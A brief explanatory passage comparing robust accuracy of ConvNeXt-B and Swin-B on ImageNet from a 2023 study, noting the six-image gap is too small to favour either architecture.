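In Singh and colleagues' 2023 comparison on ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem had the highest robust accuracy at 56.28%, followed by Swin-B, a transformer, at 56.16%. The difference is six images out of 5,000, which is too small to favour either type of network. These rankings do not establish which architectures lead in 2026.
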